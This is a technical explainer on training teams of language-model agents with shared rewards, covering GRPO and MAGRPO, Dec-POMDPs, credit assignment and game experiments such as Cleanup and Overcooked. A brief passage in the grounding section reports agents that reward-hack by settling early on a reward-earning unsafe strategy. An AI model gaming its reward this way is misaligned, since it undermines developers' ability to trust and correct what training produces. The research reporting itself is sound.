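# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for teams of language-model agents

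## What does it mean to train a team of language models on one shared reward?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program so that choices that led to a high reward (a numerical score) become more frequent. For most of the field's history, the agents were small neural networks that played video games, moved warehouse robots or timed traffic lights. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) calls the learning "cooperative" only when all the agents share a single reward.

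*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two language models, each with about three billion weights, write one Python program together. Both receive the text of a programming problem. The helper writes a function named aux that might be useful, and the main coder writes the function the problem asks for. The main coder's prompt mentions that aux exists but gives no hint of what it does. In the simplest version, the models write at the same time and exchange no messages. A script then joins the two pieces and scores the result in levels, checking whether both functions are present, whether the syntax is valid, what share of the unit tests (small checks against known right answers) the program passes, and whether the main function calls aux and does some real work of its own.

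One of the problems is to write a function that returns x if a number n is prime and y otherwise. In a solution that Liu and colleagues show, the helper tests whether n is prime and the main function uses the result to choose x or y. The two functions work only because they fit together. If the helper had returned a list of factors, the same main function would have failed the tests.

### How a score changes a model

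A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next output based on what it has seen. A language model's policy is the network itself, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) determine the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to final result, and the reward is that attempt's numerical score. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where θ is the weights, τ is a rollout, and E is the average over rollouts produced by the policy.

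Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive a whole family of training methods from this quantity. The training program needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the derivation uses an identity, ∇p = p ∇log p, that turns the sum into an average over sampled rollouts. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's reactions. The reactions do not depend on the weights, so they drop out, which leaves

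∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of token aₜ after the text sₜ. In practice the model makes some attempts, and the program pushes up the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's reward. Nothing in the formula requires a gradient through the unit tests. They only have to return a number.

When all rewards are positive, this rule reinforces poor attempts too, though less than good ones, and learning is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so the terms the baseline adds cancel out. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. An attempt becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

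Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished text. For language models the critic is usually about as large as the model it serves, and it has to learn from a reward that arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the critic and introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that work), and the group's average reward becomes the baseline:

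advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at one problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO also limits how much an update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7%.

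### The standard model of a team with private information

In a team, no member sees everything. The standard way to describe this is as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Liu and colleagues applied its parts to language models, and the right-hand column applies them to the coding pair.

| Element | General meaning | For the two coding models |
|---|---|---|
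| Agents | The decision-makers | The helper and the main coder, each with its own weights |
| State | The full situation, which no agent observes directly | The problem, the code so far, the checking tools, what the user wants |
| Observations | What each agent gets to see | A private prompt and, in later turns, error reports |
| Actions | What each agent can do | Any text the model can write in reply |
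| Transition | How the joint actions change the state | New code replaces old code and the tools produce new reports |
| Reward | One number for the state and the joint action | The score of the combined program |
| Horizon | The maximum number of steps | The turn limit of the dialogue |

Liu and colleagues divide the state into a part that software can read and the user's own situation, which it cannot. The reward depends only on the readable part, so the unit tests stand in for what the user wants.

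The agents cannot see the state, so each one acts on its history, which consists of the prompts it has received and the replies it has given. Its policy assigns a probability to each reply given only that history, and the team's joint policy is the product of the members' policies. Once the prompts have gone out, the helper's choice of function therefore cannot influence what the main coder writes in the same turn. Any fit between the helper's function and the main coder's code must come from earlier training, the wording of the prompts, or messages that arrive as later observations. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but also lets an agent's reply depend on received messages and on tools.

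Private information makes the problem far harder in theory. An agent that sees the full state needs one action per state, whereas a team member needs one for every history of observations it might have, and the number of histories multiplies with each step. With two possible actions and two possible observations, by Amato's count, one agent has 128 deterministic policies over three steps and about 2.1 billion over five. A pair of agents has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies over five steps. Finding the best one takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Training starts from whatever the models already learned from text and improves the team a little at a time, rather than searching for the best joint policy.

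The Dec-POMDP does not specify what counts as one action. If each token is an action, the agent chooses from the model's vocabulary and an episode may run to thousands of steps. If the whole response is the action, the number of possible actions is astronomical, but the coding pair finishes in one or two steps. Liu and colleagues chose whole responses, arguing that a score for a single token is seldom informative. The weight update still applies the response's advantage to every token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. However, an agent can no longer react to a teammate in the middle of a reply. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) instead has each agent choose from a set of longer behaviours, which end at different times for different agents, and an agent chooses again when its own behaviour ends.

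### Why each learner faces a moving target

During training, one program can read every prompt, every reply and the joint score, but during execution each agent has only its own history. This arrangement is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). One alternative is a single controller that chooses every agent's actions, but its options grow exponentially with the number of agents. The other is to train each agent separately, using only its own data and the reward. Amato acknowledges that CTDE has never had a formal definition, and he counts as centralised training any information or coordination that the agents will lack during execution. The coding pair's training involves little centralisation. Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, compares the scores of several joint attempts, much as GRPO compares the scores of one model's attempts.

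Training the helper and the main coder at the same time creates a problem called non-stationarity, which can keep independent learners from ever settling. The main coder is part of the helper's environment. If the main coder's weights stayed fixed, the helper would face an ordinary single-agent task, but they change with every update. For example, the main coder might begin by ignoring aux and solving each problem alone, so the quality of aux has no effect on the tests. When the main coder later starts to call aux, the same helper code determines whether the program passes, and what the helper had learned about the value of its options is out of date.

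This problem is less serious than it sounds for policy-gradient methods. Amato credits Peshkin and colleagues (2000) with showing that if all the agents update at the same time and on the same joint rollouts, their separate updates add up to one step of gradient ascent on the team's average reward. This works because the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient for the helper's weights contains only the helper's own term multiplied by the joint reward. The team then converges to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. This guarantee doesn't hold when agents update at different times or on different data. It also doesn't ensure that the team finds the best joint policy, and Amato knows of no method that learns from experience alone and is certain to find it.

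### Prompted teams and trained teams

Many language-model teams involve no training. In a prompted team, instructions alone organise the members. Frameworks such as AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev work this way, and their developers set by hand who speaks to whom. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) lists ten frameworks for language-model teams and marks only two as involving training.

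Prompting requires few resources and works with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change, but it does not update those weights in response to results. If the main coder keeps guessing wrongly what aux returns, neither model learns from the failures, and somebody has to notice and rewrite the prompts. Amato cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues (2025) of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The largest share of failures came from the way the systems were organised rather than from the models themselves. For instance, agents repeated finished work or did not recognise that the task was over. This is a reason to improve the organisation, which can be done through training or through better design by hand.

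### One reward or several

Training a team also requires choosing which score each agent is trained to maximize. An individual reward scores each agent on its own result, while a shared reward gives every agent the team's score. Liu and colleagues use a two-agent game to show how individual rewards can go wrong. Each agent picks X or Y once, without seeing the other's pick. The table gives the team's total and two ways of dividing it, with agent 1's part first.

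| Picks of agents 1 and 2 | Team total | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| X, Y | 7 | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| Y, X | 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |
| Y, Y | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under split A, an agent whose partner picks X earns 5 with X and 4 with Y, so both agents stay with X and the team earns 10. Under split B, an agent whose partner picks X earns 5 with X but 6 with Y, so it moves to Y. The partner now earns 1 with X and would earn 0 with Y, so it stays with X. The team earns 7 instead of the available 10, but neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Split B has another equilibrium in which both agents pick X or Y with equal probability and the team earns 6 on average. Split B also gives each agent a moving target, because one agent's learning can reverse the other's best choice. X is the better reply to a partner that picks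 X less than half the time, and Y is better if the partner picks X more often than that.

With a shared reward, both agents receive the full total. Each agent then does better by choosing X whatever its partner does, receiving 10 instead of 7 if the partner chooses X and 7 instead of 0 if the partner chooses Y. The only equilibrium is for both to choose X, which gives a total of 10.

The example proves that a bad split can lower the team's total reward, but not that every split does, since split A is harmless. It also doesn't prove that a shared reward always leads to the best result. If the totals were 10 for X, X, 7 for Y, Y and 0 for any mismatch, a pair that had settled on Y, Y would get 0 if either agent switched alone, even though both receive the same reward. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest between the agents and spares the designer the search for a safe split, which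 Liu and colleagues expect to become harder with more agents and longer tasks. However, it gives the agents no information about which of them earned it.

### The comparison every team has to face

A team uses more computation than one model making one attempt, so its score means little until someone compares it with a single model given several attempts. The simplest such comparison is best-of-N: run N independent attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

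1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and N = 4, this gives 1 − 0.7^4, or about 0.76. A team of four that solves 60% of such tasks succeeds twice as often as a single attempt but less often than four copies that don't communicate.

The formula holds for one task at a time. Averages over many tasks climb more slowly, because extra attempts do not help on tasks the model can never solve. If p is 0.6 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average for one attempt is again 0.3, but four attempts solve only 49%. Liu and colleagues measured best-of-N, under the name pass@k, for a single seven-billion-weight coding model on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The model solved 67.7% with three attempts and 83.9% with ten. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 98% with ten. A fair comparison therefore needs measured best-of-N results on the same tasks, because putting a single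 average into the formula overstates how many tasks independent attempts solve.

Best-of-N also assumes a way to recognise a success. Unit tests can do this for code, but a summary or a plan may have no such check, so the system must choose an answer another way, such as by majority vote. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the majority vote but not the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Training seems to have made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve. A trained team could likewise do clearly better than its baseline when each gets one attempt, but no better than best-of-N.

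## Can rewards from an environment ground a language model's actions?

A language model learns from text how people usually describe a kitchen, but that description may be wrong for a particular simulated kitchen. The model may also describe the right step and then take a different one. Grounding means tying the model's words and choices to their actual effects in an environment. Reinforcement learning is an obvious way to attempt this because the reward depends on what happened, not on how plausible the text sounds.

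### Describing an action and performing it

Researchers say a model has a knowing-doing gap when it can write out a correct procedure for a problem, even as working code, but fails to carry it out (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a simple game to measure the gap between what a model calculates and what it does. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB) scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it, and presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, to write out this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. The model identified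 the right button in 87% of its calculations. But after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The gap also appears in a newer reasoning model with 20 billion weights. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the model through 3,194 decisions in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, and questioned it separately about its surroundings. In three cases the model correctly answered that a wall blocked one direction but then moved in that direction. Three cases cannot show how common this is, but a larger count is also evidence of the gap. The model's preferred move changed 682 times while it was reasoning, but any of its answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. Better information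 about the grid would probably not have prevented most of the bad moves.

### The first experiments with online reward

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) let a language model learn from the results of its own actions. Their aim, which they called functional grounding, was to align the model's internal processing of words with how an environment behaves, so that the model can use those words to solve tasks there. They used Flan-T5, with 780 million weights, in a grid world described in text. The agent received an instruction, such as going to a certain object, and had six commands, including "turn left" and "go forward". A program computed the probability the model gave to the text of each command, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and sampled a command from them. The reinforcement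 learning algorithm PPO then updated the model using a reward for reaching the goal.

The model succeeded in 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. A version without pretraining on text stayed below 20% even after 1.5 million steps, so pretraining made learning much faster. On the simplest task, the model trained with rewards reached 82%, compared with 73% for a model trained to copy a perfect player's moves.

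Training tied particular command words to their effects, and little of this grounding carried over to other words with the same meaning. Replacing object names with invented ones lowered the success rate by only 13%, but replacing the commands with synonyms lowered it by 87%, to 12%. When the researchers translated the simplest task into French, the model succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random moves.

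In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, in two richer settings, a simulated kitchen and a simulated household. When asked to make a salad, the model tends to put the tomato and the lettuce on the same cutting board, but in this kitchen a board holds only one item. A model can discover this rule only by trying. The model learned to prepare the simpler of two salads optimally after 10,000 samples and the harder one after 80,000, whereas a small network trained from scratch needed more than 500,000 steps for the harder one. A model that had learned to heat a pancake also completed a different household task, fetching snacks and turning on the television, in 97% of attempts. However, training the small network still took far less time and computation overall, because the language model had to score every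 valid action at every step.

These experiments involved one agent. *Verco* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to two cooking agents that send each other messages, but used the reward to train only their actions. The agents learned to write messages by imitating GPT-4, which saw both agents' observations when it wrote the examples.

### Why training on raw actions failed

Reward can only reinforce success that occurs at least occasionally. In Carta and colleagues' simplest task, even random moves succeeded often enough. Yi Mao and Andrew Perrault describe a task where they don't in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*. In the game Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard for 150 steps. Apples grow back only while dirt in the river stays below a threshold. The team scores by eating apples and earns nothing directly for cleaning the river.

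Each agent was a copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, and chose one basic action at a time, such as moving, turning or firing a beam that cleans dirt. According to the prompt in the first step of one episode, the agent was facing west and the nearest dirt lay to the north. The model fired the beam, which hit only sand. Across 5,250 decisions in five episodes, it fired the beam 95.8% of the time, did nothing the other 4.2%, and never moved or turned. After Mao and Perrault trained the agents by reward on the same basic actions, the share of beam shots rose to 98.4%, and the team still collected no apples.

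The arithmetic of the update explains why reward had so little effect. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the agent samples action a, the policy gradient changes the score of any action b in proportion to

advantage × (1 − π(b)) if b is the sampled action
advantage × (−π(b)) if it is not

where π(b) is the current probability of b. Suppose the beam has a probability of 0.958, doing nothing has 0.042, and turning has almost zero. If the agent fires and the attempt has an advantage of −1, the score for the beam falls by 0.042 units, the score for doing nothing rises by 0.042, and the score for turning barely changes. A penalty for firing therefore makes the agent more likely to stand still, not more likely to turn. Turning gains much only if the agent happens to try it during an attempt that goes better than average.

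In practice even the penalty was missing, because nearly every attempt scored zero and so most advantages were zero. The untrained model had never turned in 5,250 decisions, and a training round in Cleanup had only 4,200, spread over four joint attempts.

Mao and Perrault conclude that training sharpened a preference the model already had. But a group in which every attempt scores zero cannot raise the beam's share either. The rise of 2.6 percentage points probably comes from rare groups with unequal scores or from chance, since they ran this comparison with a single training seed (one setting of the random choices in training). The result does show that reward did not weaken the preference.

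Groups without any signal are also common outside games. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), every advantage was zero in 74% of training groups on MBPP, a set of Python exercises. A nonzero reward is not always enough either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that settled on a strategy that earned reward early, before they had found the safe one. Neither prompts to explore nor a training term that favours varied choices prevented this. Schmied and colleagues had more success in the button game, where an extra reward for each untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. But cleaning a river requires a series of correct actions rather than one press of a new button.

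### Options, menus and private adapters

Mao and Perrault solved the problem by having the model choose between options instead of basic moves. An option, also called a macro-action, is a behaviour that lasts for several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh defined it in 1999 by three parts: the situations in which an agent may start it, the rule that selects basic moves while it runs, and the condition that ends it. "Clean the dirt at (4, 5)" is one option. Once the language model picks it, ordinary software finds the shortest route, turns the agent towards the dirt and fires the beam. Teams of small networks used options earlier, for instance in the salad-making task of *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

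An option helps only if the agent picks it when it can work, so Mao and Perrault show each agent a menu of currently feasible options. They build the menu in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the game's source code and drafts the options. Each comes with a test that checks whether it had the promised effect.
2. A policy that picks options at random plays the game, and a program records which options succeed. For one Overcooked kitchen this took 4,000 episodes and about 70 seconds on one processor core.
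3. The program searches the record for conditions under which an option always fails. It adopts a condition as a rule for hiding the option if the condition covers at least five failures and not a single success. One such rule hides "start cooking" when the pot is empty, a choice that had failed 31,887 times.
4. At each decision the agent sees the remaining options as a lettered list. The program shuffles the letters every time, because models tend to favour the letter A.

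Step 2 has to use random choices because a language model explores too little. When Mao and Perrault let an untrained model play the trial episodes instead, it never reached the later stages of cooking. The program then found 2 rules instead of 36, at roughly 400 times the cost.

The rules depend only on whether an option can work, not on reward. But the menu also helps the agents in ways besides removing impossible choices. The software that builds it may use parts of the game state that an agent cannot see, so an option's presence can reveal something the agent did not observe. The menu also reduces the number of decisions. In Cleanup, the model chooses on about 40% of the steps, so the credit for a final score is spread over fewer choices.

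The agents in Cleanup also have to do different jobs, so each has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model that they all share. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W. The agent then uses W + BA, and training changes only B and A.

All the agents receive the same advantage, computed from the team's total score as in MAGRPO, but each adapter learns only from its own agent's decisions. Suppose one agent happens to clean a lot and another to eat a lot in an attempt that scores well. The update makes the first agent more likely to clean and the second more likely to eat. With a single shared adapter, both changes would go into the same weights and push every agent towards the same mixture of cleaning and eating.

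### What each part contributed

Mao and Perrault tested the parts by removing or replacing them one at a time. Besides Cleanup, they used an Overcooked kitchen, in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup, and Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples from six patches. An apple grows back only while another remains on its patch. The table gives average team scores over 20 test episodes.

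| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, raw actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, menu | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Trained, raw actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, options written freely without a menu | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Trained, menu, private adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

In Cleanup, the agents needed every part of the method. When they shared an adapter, the team's score occasionally jumped to about 55 apples during training and then fell back, because one set of weights could not keep some agents cleaning while others ate. Without the menu, agents often wrote options that were impossible at that moment, and scores varied widely from episode to episode.

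In Harvest, by contrast, the menu alone took an untrained model from 0 to 77 apples, and training added about 19 more, so most of the improvement came from the software rather than reward. In Mao and Perrault's games, reward grounded the choice of what to do next, while a path planner handled movement. No agent in the full method had to learn that it must face the dirt before firing, whereas Carta and colleagues' agent learned to turn and move by itself.

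The ablations used one model, one training seed and an earlier version of the menu with hand-picked rules. Mao and Perrault tested the full method more broadly, using four models with at most about four billion weights each and five training seeds per model. Every model scored well above zero in every game, but the results in Cleanup varied widely. The model with the best average there, 106 apples, had a standard deviation of 51 across seeds.

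In one logged decision, a language model trained to act as a cook made a sensible choice despite describing the kitchen incorrectly. The cook was holding an onion, and both pots were empty. The model had to describe the state of the kitchen on one line and give its choice on another. It wrote that the soup was cooking, but then chose to put the onion in a pot. The team's reward was based on the number of soups delivered and did not depend on whether the description was accurate.

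### When does a high reward mean cooperation?

Mao and Perrault also recorded what each agent did, because a team score does not show how the agents earned it. In Cleanup, they found that the agents had divided the labour without being assigned roles. Three agents stayed in the orchard and ate apples, three stayed by the river and cleaned it without eating, and the seventh barely moved. The cleaners had learned work that earned reward only through the apples other agents ate, so rewarding each agent for its own apples would not have encouraged it. They checked this division of roles for one training seed.

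The Overcooked team delivered 6.8 soups per episode with much less cooperation. Each cook in this kitchen can reach everything needed to make soup alone, and the cooks never passed each other anything. One used 69% of its choices to load onions and also handled the later stages, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Mao and Perrault describe this as one worker and one idler, but their test of each cook alone suggests a slightly milder reading. The cooks delivered four soups and two soups on their own. The team delivered more than either did alone, so the second cook probably contributed something between its waits. Whether separate rewards would make the idle cook work is a problem of credit assignment.

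Mao and Perrault then trained a pair in a second kitchen, where one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. An untrained pair delivered nothing, and the trained pair delivered 7.57 soups on average. Every soup required a cook to pass ingredients across the counter, so the score in this kitchen proves that hand-offs took place. The cooks may not have adjusted to each other, however, because two fixed routines, with one cook putting onions on the counter and the other collecting them, could produce the same result. The evidence for hand-offs also comes from a single layout.

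In Harvest, training changed the team's behaviour more than the reward showed. In a separate 400-step test, training raised the score from 77 to 98 apples, a moderate gain given how much scores varied between episodes. The untrained team destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while the trained team kept an average of 2.5 alive to the end. About two of the trained agents harvested while the others waited. Their waiting preserved the food supply, unlike the idle waiting in the first kitchen, but only the condition of the patches shows this.

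These games suggest that a shared reward can ground task competence if the agents sometimes succeed and their available actions make success reachable. The reward produces cooperation when the score depends on it, but may produce none when one agent can do the work. Mao and Perrault tested this only with small models in three games, each needing its own set of options.

Independent evidence comes from agents that are not language models. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, paired four kinds of trained Overcooked agents with human players. They counted how often one player's action enabled a later action by the other that contributed to a finished soup, as when one player leaves an onion on the counter and the other cooks it. This count had a correlation of 0.81 with the score in a kitchen where the players had to cooperate, but only 0.19 in one where cooperation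 was optional. People in the second kitchen often started such joint actions, but the agents failed to respond to 70% to 98% of these attempts.

Similar measures exist for teams of language models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measures how often agents truthfully answer requests for help and, separately, how often they finish a task once they have everything it requires. A team can score well on the second measure and badly on the first.

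Biswas and colleagues attribute the lack of cooperation partly to insufficient exploration, with agents settling on working alone before they have tried working together often enough to learn it. In a preliminary experiment, they added a reward for joint actions that contributed to a soup. Agents trained with this extra reward cooperated increasingly during training, while agents trained only on the score hardly changed. Both groups earned about the same task reward. Cooperating therefore did not produce noticeably more soup in that kitchen, so rewarding only soup gave the agents little reason to learn it.

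## How does one team reward change every agent's weights?

Liu and colleagues train their pairs of models with multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO), which compares several joint attempts at the same task and uses the comparison to update every agent. The agents do not have to share weights, see each other's prompts or exchange messages.

### One training step

For the coding pair, a training step goes as follows:

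1. The training program draws a problem and gives each agent its own prompt.
2. Each agent writes G replies. The program joins the helper's first reply to the main coder's first reply, the second to the second, and so on, which makes G joint attempts.
3. A script scores each joint attempt. If turns remain, each agent gets a new prompt with feedback and replies again.
4. For each attempt and turn, the program adds up the rewards from that turn to the end.
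5. It subtracts the group's average from each total. The difference is the advantage.
6. It updates each agent's weights, using that agent's own replies and the common advantage.

Steps 4 and 5 correspond to the first formula and step 6 to the second:

A(g, t) = R(g, t) − (1/G) Σₖ R(k, t), where R(g, t) = r(g, t) + r(g, t+1) + … + r(g, H−1)

J(θᵢ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_g A(g, t) × log πᵢ(aᵢ(g, t) | hᵢ(g, t)) ]

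Here g is the index of the attempt, t is the turn (counted from zero), H is the number of turns, and r is the team's reward. For agent i, θᵢ is the weights, aᵢ is the reply, and hᵢ is the history. The advantage A has no index i, so it is the same for every agent. Their updates differ only because the agents wrote different replies to different prompts.

Suppose a joint attempt scores 0.4 in the first turn and 0.9 in the second. The first-turn replies get a total of 1.3 because they may have made the later success possible. The second-turn replies get 0.9 because they could not have affected the earlier score.

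In the first turn, all attempts start from the same prompts, so the group's average is a fair baseline. By the second turn, one pair may be repairing a nearly finished program and another a broken one, so a good repair of a bad draft can end up below average. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out this problem with applying ordinary GRPO to teams.

A critic that reads all the agents' texts could give each situation its own baseline. Liu and colleagues use a group average instead, because such critics scale poorly to the enormous number of possible texts. They tested it only on short tasks. *History Matters* (2026) describes centralised information as useful for estimating returns over long horizons, so a group average may work less well on longer tasks.

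### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose the coding pair makes four attempts at a program that returns x if n is prime and y otherwise. To keep the numbers simple, a working program scores 1 and any other program scores 0.

| Attempt | Helper's function | Main function | Score | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct prime test with a needless extra loop | Correct | 1 | +0.75 |
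| 2 | Correct prime test | Returns x and y the wrong way round | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Returns a list of factors | Expects true or false | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Contains a syntax error | Correct | 0 | −0.25 |

The average score is 0.25, so the first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the first attempt, including the needless loop. It also lowers the probability of the helper's correct prime test in the second attempt, because the main coder made a mistake.

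Training can still work because the four advantages add up to zero. If an agent writes the same opening line in all four attempts, their effects on that line's probability cancel out. A correct prime test will appear in winning attempts more often than a faulty one, so it becomes more likely over many groups. The probability of a needless loop that doesn't affect the result should rise and fall about equally over many groups, though it may move either way by chance in any single group.

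Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, observed this side effect in trained teams. They gave every role the same reward for a correct final answer and then graded each role's own output. Wrong and unfinished solutions earned reward whenever the team's final answer was right. One of Liu and colleagues' programs shows how this can happen in code. The helper's function crashes on certain inputs, and the main function catches the error and runs its own solution. If such a program scores above the group's average, the update makes the faulty helper function more likely too.

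Ordinary GRPO would also divide these advantages by the standard deviation, giving 1.73 and −0.58. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this version for teams. The division changes how much each group counts. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 would produce the same advantages, although the attempts are almost equally good. MAGRPO leaves out the division, so these scores give advantages of 0.0075 and −0.0025, and the group has hardly any effect.

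### Why MAGRPO drops clipping and the KL penalty

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the attempts. The algorithms therefore multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and they clip this ratio to limit how much one batch can change the model. If the program uses each batch for only one update, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

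Liu and colleagues give this reason in their preprint. In the conference version, they say only that they left out clipping for simplicity. The preprint's reason is strictly true only for one-turn training. With several turns, the published algorithm updates the weights for the last turn first and then works backwards, so the later updates use text generated with slightly older weights. The mismatch is probably small, because the learning rate in these runs was only five millionths.

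GRPO's other safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Liu and colleagues set the penalty to zero so that the agents could move further from their original behaviour. That makes sense for a model that has to learn to work with a partner, but it also removes a safeguard against losing other abilities. However, they list a penalty weight of 0.02 in the settings for their writing experiments. *DecArena* (2026) trains agents on groups of eight complete team attempts and uses the same weight to keep the model near a version first trained on examples.

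### One model for everyone or one model each

In MAGRPO, each agent has its own weights. A team can instead share one set of weights, with each role specified in the prompt. Training then pools every role's replies, which gives the model more data but mixes the roles' updates, as in the Cleanup game. A compromise is to give each role its own adapter on a shared frozen model.

Training two full models takes about twice the memory of training one, because each needs its own weights, gradients and optimiser statistics. Adapters need much less memory. Zeng and colleagues use adapters of rank 64, so the thin matrices B and A have an inner dimension of 64. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, which holds about 4.2 million numbers, B and A together hold 262,144, so each additional role adds only about 6% as many numbers as the full matrix.

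Researchers can also save memory by scheduling the models. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) reserve a separate group of graphics processors for each model. Feng and colleagues let all the models share the same processors and unload a model while it is idle.

Sharing weights does not reduce the compute needed for rollouts, because every role still has to write its replies. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* reports that joint training multiplies the compute for rollouts and gradients by the number of agents, which limited Mao and Perrault to small models. Zhao and colleagues found that one round of training on coding problems took about five minutes with a single agent, including four for writing the attempts, and about ten minutes with two agents working over several turns. In games, however, the team's rollouts took 1.5 minutes and the single agent's took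 2.8, because the team finished in fewer turns.

Whether agents learn better with shared or separate weights depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using a modified GRPO that adds a score for each agent's own work. With 1.7 billion weights per model, a coder and a tester solved 24.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when they had separate weights, and 20.9% when they shared them. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the shared model did better, with 39.6% against 35.2%. The two mathematics roles overlap more than the coder and tester roles do, so each can probably benefit from the other's training data.

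Separate models can become specialists. In a route-finding task, one of Zhao and colleagues' agents wrote code to find a path, and the other checked the result and chose the moves. The trained team succeeded in 96% of tasks. Swapping the two models' roles reduced the success rate to 6%.

Separate training can also fail. Feng and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train teams of three agents, using models with seven billion weights each, to answer questions by searching for evidence. The team with shared weights averaged 41.5%. The team with separate weights averaged only 28.0% because it had learned to stop calling its search agent. On mathematics, with models of eight billion weights, the teams scored almost the same, 57.8% with shared weights and 58.1% with separate weights.

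Zeng and colleagues tested 36 combinations of team, task, model size and weight sharing. Separate adapters learned faster than a shared model and usually reached a higher peak. Part of the reason was that training averaged each reply's loss over its tokens, so each token of a judge's short verdict counted far more than each token of a long solution. The verdicts therefore had too much influence on the shared model's updates, and the agents that wrote solutions learned slowly. After the researchers corrected this imbalance, the shared model learned as fast and peaked as high as the separate adapters, though it also declined after its peak, as some of the separate adapters had. They trained each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

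### Writing experiments

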